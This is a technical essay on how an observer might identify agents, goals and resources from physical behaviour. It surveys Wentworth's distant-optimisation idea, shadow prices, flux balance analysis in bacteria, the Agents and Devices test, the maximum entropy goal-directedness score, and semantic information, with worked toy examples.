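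This test gives the right answer for a star. If something heats the core slightly, the core expands and its reactions slow down, so the disturbance dies away. The test works less well for a flame, because one dropped match can burn down a forest. We might exclude the match by counting how many results someone could choose between by using it. A dollar can pay to move any of millions of objects, whereas a match can only determine whether the forest burns. But tiny differences in the weather also lead to a great variety of distant results, and nobody can choose among them. To distinguish the weather from a delivery company, we have to know whether anything can select the result, which is close to asking whether there is an agent.

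### Steering things far away

Wentworth's own approach began with the familiar problem that even a rock can be described as optimising for whatever it does. In *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), he proposed counting only the optimisation of things far away, with many layers of causes in between, as when somebody plans a party days before it happens. A bacterium swimming towards food seems to be a counterexample, because the chemicals it follows are right beside it. Wentworth replied that the bacterium is optimising its own future state, which is far away in time.

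Most of what happens at an agent's surface makes no difference at a distance. Air molecules bump into a person's hair, but little of this affects the other side of the room except through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth called the information that passes through all the layers between the agent and a distant point a summary, and argued that it is typically small. He then defined an agent's actions and observations as the contents of this summary in each direction. Where we draw the agent's boundary then matters less, because much the same information reaches the far end of the road whether or not we count a driver's car as part of her.

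Any utility function $u$ over a distant variable $X$ produces an equivalent one over the agent's actions:

$$u'(A) = E\bigl[u(X)\mid do(A)\bigr],$$

where $do(A)$ means that we set the action to $A$ and see what follows. The reverse need not hold, so a requirement to optimise something distant might exclude the rock. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet shown that it excludes anything.

A test based only on distant effects doesn't seem to exclude a star. A star keeps a planet hundreds of degrees warmer than it would otherwise be, and this effect depends on a very small summary of the star, its brightness. But the star doesn't respond to the planet, so if we moved the planet further out, the star wouldn't brighten to keep it warm. When a reader asked about a rock whose state determines which buttons a person presses, Wentworth said that the essay had not addressed robustness to changes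 in the environment, which he considered another necessary condition. Adam Shimi, who had first suggested the idea of distant optimisation to him, raised the harder problem that an agent bad at reaching its goals may look like no agent at all. Being able to tell a human from a rock doesn't show that we could recognise such an agent.

### The cashier and the assembly line

In his series of essays, johnswentworth followed the measuring-stick question with *Distributed Decisions*, and part of it proposes the solution he had promised.

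In a large company, a cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if the station spends an extra 10 cents per item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more, and if the line makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's stores have to sell 10,000 fewer. So decisions in distant places affect each other mainly through a few totals, such as dollars spent and items made. Wentworth proposed that resources are, roughly, the totals that the decisions can change. A program could in principle find such totals from the physics of the world, without being given the concept of a dollar.

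*Distributed Decisions* calls this "still just an intuitive story". Wentworth required two properties of a measuring stick and thought additivity was the more restrictive. He relied on another of his essays for the claim that summaries of distant information can be written as sums over local variables. A reader was puzzled that the summary is supposed to stay unchanged over a distance, whereas people use resources up, but then noticed that money survives being spent because someone else receives it. Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions and that a resource probably had to meet some further condition about control or ownership.

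Even if the claim about sums is correct, it doesn't identify which totals anyone wants more of. For example, two halves of a tank of gas, separated by a movable, leaky wall, affect each other mainly through the total energy, volume and number of molecules on each side. These totals add, but nothing in the tank makes decisions. The proposal could therefore give Wentworth's program a useful list of candidates, but the program would still need to identify which are resources.

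### The same price everywhere

One way to test a candidate is to see how a system divides a limited supply of it. If the system uses the supply well, one more unit must be worth the same in every use, just as Robert's hospital needed a single price per life. Economists call the value of one more unit a shadow price, because it can guide decisions even if nobody charges it.

Suppose we discover a colony of unknown creatures that receives 100 blue grains a day and divides them between two chambers. The first chamber makes $8\sqrt{x}$ units of wax from $x$ grains, and the second makes $6\sqrt{y}$ units from $y$ grains. One more grain adds about $4/\sqrt{x}$ units in the first chamber and $3/\sqrt{y}$ in the second.

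| Grains in each chamber | Extra wax per grain, first chamber | Extra wax per grain, second chamber | Total wax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 99.0 |
| 64 and 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 98.4 |

If the colony settles on a split of 64 and 36, and finds the new best split after we partly block a chamber, the grains look like a resource for making wax, with a shadow price of half a unit of wax per grain.

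The inference is much weaker if the chambers make different things. Suppose the second chamber makes thread instead of wax. An equal division is then best for a colony that values a unit of thread at 4/3 units of wax, and every other division is best for some other relative value. To learn anything, we have to check whether the same relative value also fits a third use, or the same two uses on a day with fewer grains. In general, suppose a system can't get more of any one good $u_i$ without giving up some of another. Under the usual conditions for such problems, it acts as though it were maximising a weighted sum

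$$P_1u_1 + P_2u_2 + \dots + P_mu_m,$$

and the weights are its prices. We can always find weights for a single choice, so the evidence comes from finding the same weights in many choices.

Unfortunately, ordinary matter has common prices too. When a spoon stands in a cup of tea, energy flows between them until one more joule would add the same amount of entropy to either:

$$\frac{dS_{\text{spoon}}}{dE} = \frac{dS_{\text{tea}}}{dE} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

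Here entropy replaces the wax, energy replaces the grains, and the shadow price of energy is one divided by the temperature. The spoon and the tea even return to a common price if we disturb them. A program that treated every common price as a sign of an agent would therefore mistake the spoon and tea for one.

A common price can also mislead us where there are real agents. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth said he had once looked for the utility function of a financial market. The coherence theorems seemed to imply that the market had one, because it is extremely hard to extract free money from it. He eventually learned that even an ideal market need not have a utility function, because the rate at which it will exchange one share for another can depend on its past trades.

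Suppose two traders together own 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. One always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple, and the other keeps two thirds of his in Google. If they are equally rich, the shares trade one for one. If earlier trades have left her with three quarters of the wealth, an Apple share costs 1.4 Google shares, even though the two traders together still own the same shares. Both traders face the same price at any moment, but an observer who took that price for the market's preference between shares would find that the preference changed whenever wealth shifted between the traders.

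### What a bacterium would pay for sugar

Biologists already calculate shadow prices for bacteria with a method called flux balance analysis. They start with a list of the chemical reactions in a cell and limits on how fast it can take in nutrients. They also require the cell to make each internal chemical as fast as it uses it up. Many combinations of reaction rates satisfy these constraints, so the biologists choose the one that is best for some objective, usually growth.

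Here is a toy version. A cell can take in 10 units of sugar and 12 of oxygen an hour. Respiration turns one unit of sugar and two of oxygen into 5 units of growth, while fermentation turns one unit of sugar into 2 units of growth without oxygen. The cell grows fastest if it respires 6 units of sugar and ferments 4, which gives $6\times5 + 4\times2 = 38$ units of growth. It could only ferment an extra unit of sugar, so sugar has a shadow price of 2. An extra unit of oxygen would let the cell respire half a unit of sugar that it now ferments, so oxygen has a shadow price of $\tfrac12(5-2) = 1.5$. At these prices the nutrients account for all the growth:

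$$10\times2 + 12\times1.5 = 38.$$

If the cell had far more oxygen than it could use, the price of oxygen would fall to zero and the price of sugar would rise to 5.

Real bacteria sometimes grow more slowly than the model predicts. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson studied one such case, *E. coli* living on glycerol. After about 700 generations of selection for fast growth, the bacteria reached the predicted growth rate. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems* takes this to suggest that the model fails when evolution is incomplete. The result is better evidence than a fit to existing behaviour, because the prediction came before the bacteria evolved.

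Researchers can also test one objective against another. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (2013) examined seven populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for about 900 generations on lactate, a poor food for them. Their growth rate had more than doubled. Their reaction rates had moved an average of 20 per cent closer to the pattern that makes the most new cell material from each unit of lactate, and away from the pattern that makes the most ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Flux balance analysis predicted evolution better when the bacteria started further from the optimum.

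The usual objective gave the wrong answer for another bacterium, *Lactobacillus plantarum*. Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation*, explain that flux balance analysis can predict only reaction rates that give the highest yield. The model therefore predicted that *L. plantarum* would use a mixture of fermentation pathways when glucose was scarce, but the real bacterium keeps making lactate, which yields less.

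These biologists know what the cell's parts are and choose the objective themselves, and the shadow prices depend on that choice. If our toy cell maximised the amount of sugar it fermented, oxygen would be worth nothing to it. Working backwards from the reaction rates wouldn't identify the objective, because any rates at the limit of what a cell can do are best for some objective, just as any division of the grains fits some value of thread. Wentworth complained in AXRP that biologists talk about what *E. coli* is trying to do, but can't recover its goals from their detailed models of its chemistry. Flux balance analysis doesn't fill that gap, because it can show that growth is a good guess only after somebody has proposed it.

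### When a goal shortens the description

Other methods identify the agent first and the resource later. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested a test based on description length. If treating a system as an optimiser is useful, knowing its goal and its power should shorten a description of its future by more words than it takes to describe the goal.

For example, suppose a machine runs through 1,000 known mazes and makes 20 left-or-right turns in each. Listing the turns takes 20,000 bits. If the machine always takes the shortest path to the cheese, a sentence of perhaps 100 bits can replace the list. But suppose another machine always turns left. We could say that it wants to turn left, but "it always turns left" is just as short and doesn't mention a goal. Yudkowsky therefore added that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimisation. This condition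 would exclude the spoon in the tea, since a simple law of heat flow predicts its temperature without a goal. He also accepted that the result depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person's movements from the particles in her brain, without referring to her goals.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation that compares two ways to explain a system's outputs. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

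If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability of an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that agents with various goals would produce the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the corresponding average for devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent might head for any of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes. A device chose its next move from the contents of the cell in front of it and its previous move, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules.

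Suppose the triangle moves ten cells in a straight line through empty space to the red balloon. By their formulas, $M_d$ is about 1/286 and $M_g$ about 1/44, so the triangle has an 87 per cent chance of being an agent. If we had considered 1,000 possible goals instead of four, and only the red balloon fitted, $M_g$ would be about 1/11,000 and the chance would be under 3 per cent, even though the triangle made the same ten moves. More moves would reduce the influence of our initial list of goals, but after a short observation, whether we judge the triangle to be an agent may depend on that list.

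Orseau and colleagues assume that we have already identified a system with distinct inputs and outputs. Their examples also need a map of the grid and a set of goals to choose from. They describe a version that considers every computable goal and device, but one of those devices is a program that can imitate any agent. This means that treating an agent as a device never adds more than the length of that program to the description. They suggest penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, but the answer then depends on how much computation the observer can do. The later *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is also about the observer's role.

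### Moving the cheese

An experimenter who can change the world has better options than one who can only watch it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse fits this definition because it would start going left if it learned that doing so now makes the cheese drop. A flame doesn't, because it would burn whatever flammable thing it touched even if we arranged for this to set off a sprinkler that put it out. The definition also rules out the star, which doesn't respond when we move its planet.

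MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later pointed out that this method requires a causal model in which someone has already marked which variables are utilities and which are mechanisms, meaning the rules that determine how other variables behave. The modeller decides what makes a variable a mechanism. We can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two models.

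MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score that asks how well a goal predicts a system's choices. For a single choice among $n$ options, they first construct a model of an agent with utility $U$ that sees $s$ and chooses $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]}.$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises it picks the best option more reliably, like Ortega and Braun's agent as the price of a bit falls. The score is the improvement over a random guess when we use the $\beta$ that predicts the real choices best:

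$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; E\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s) - \log\frac1n\right].$$

The initials stand for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because each model is as random as its level of success allows.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, or 1 bit. Both scores equal the negentropy of the mouse's choice once we know where the cheese is. But a mouse that always goes left scores 0, even though its choice is completely predictable and so has 1 bit of negentropy, because the score counts only the order that the goal explains.

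A positive affine transformation of the utilities doesn't change the score, so MacDermott and colleagues don't have to choose a unit. Reversing the utilities doesn't change it either. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, though we could distinguish them by putting a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

They tested the score in a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. In one experiment, they made the goal area larger and scored the best policy each time:

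| Squares in the goal area | Score for the true goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal falls as the goal gets easier to reach, because success is then less impressive, though the score rises slightly at the end. The scores in the right-hand column come from a search that wasn't given the true goal. They stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal made up of only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. An observer who relied on this search would conclude that the agent had a narrower goal than it really did. The search can also fail to find the best goal, as it did in the first row.

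The rock problem returns if a goal may concern the system's own actions, because any system that behaves predictably then gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave those actions out of the goal, much as Wentworth proposed to count only distant effects. They also prove a result similar to his theorem that bits of optimisation can't increase with distance. If all of an agent's influence on next week passes through tomorrow, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without looking arbitrarily far ahead, but must still identify the decisions and variables that matter and be able to run other policies in the same environment.

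If the observer finds a goal in this way, the resources become easier to find. Any quantity that the agent could use more of to do better has a positive shadow price, which the observer can calculate as biologists do for sugar. But Wentworth wanted to use the resources to identify the agents, and this procedure has to find an agent's goal before it can identify the resources.

### Scrambling what a system knows

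In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a test that doesn't require the observer to guess a goal. A physical system usually contains a lot of information about its surroundings, in that we could learn about them by examining it. To separate the information that matters to the system from the rest, they scramble the correlations between the system and its surroundings, without changing the typical condition of either, and see whether the system survives. They measure survival by how low the system's entropy stays, and call the information it needs to survive "semantic information".

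Suppose a cell has one bit of information about whether food lies to its left or right, and five bits about the colour of a distant lamp. Scrambling the five bits doesn't change how long the cell lives, but if we scramble the one bit, the cell goes the wrong way half the time and starves, and its matter drifts into the far larger number of arrangements that a dead cell can have. Only the bit about food is semantic information, because the cell's survival depends on it. A rock's layers may contain a detailed record of an ancient climate, but the rock would last just as long with a record of a different climate, so none of that information is semantic.

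This method comes closer than the others to what Wentworth asked for, because the same physical quantity defines success for every system. The observer still has to separate the system from its surroundings, specify their initial probabilities and decide how long to wait. Survival is also a poor substitute for preference. A salmon uses a great deal of information to find its way upstream and spawn, even though it then dies. The method shows only which information a system needs to survive, not what else it would give up to get that information.
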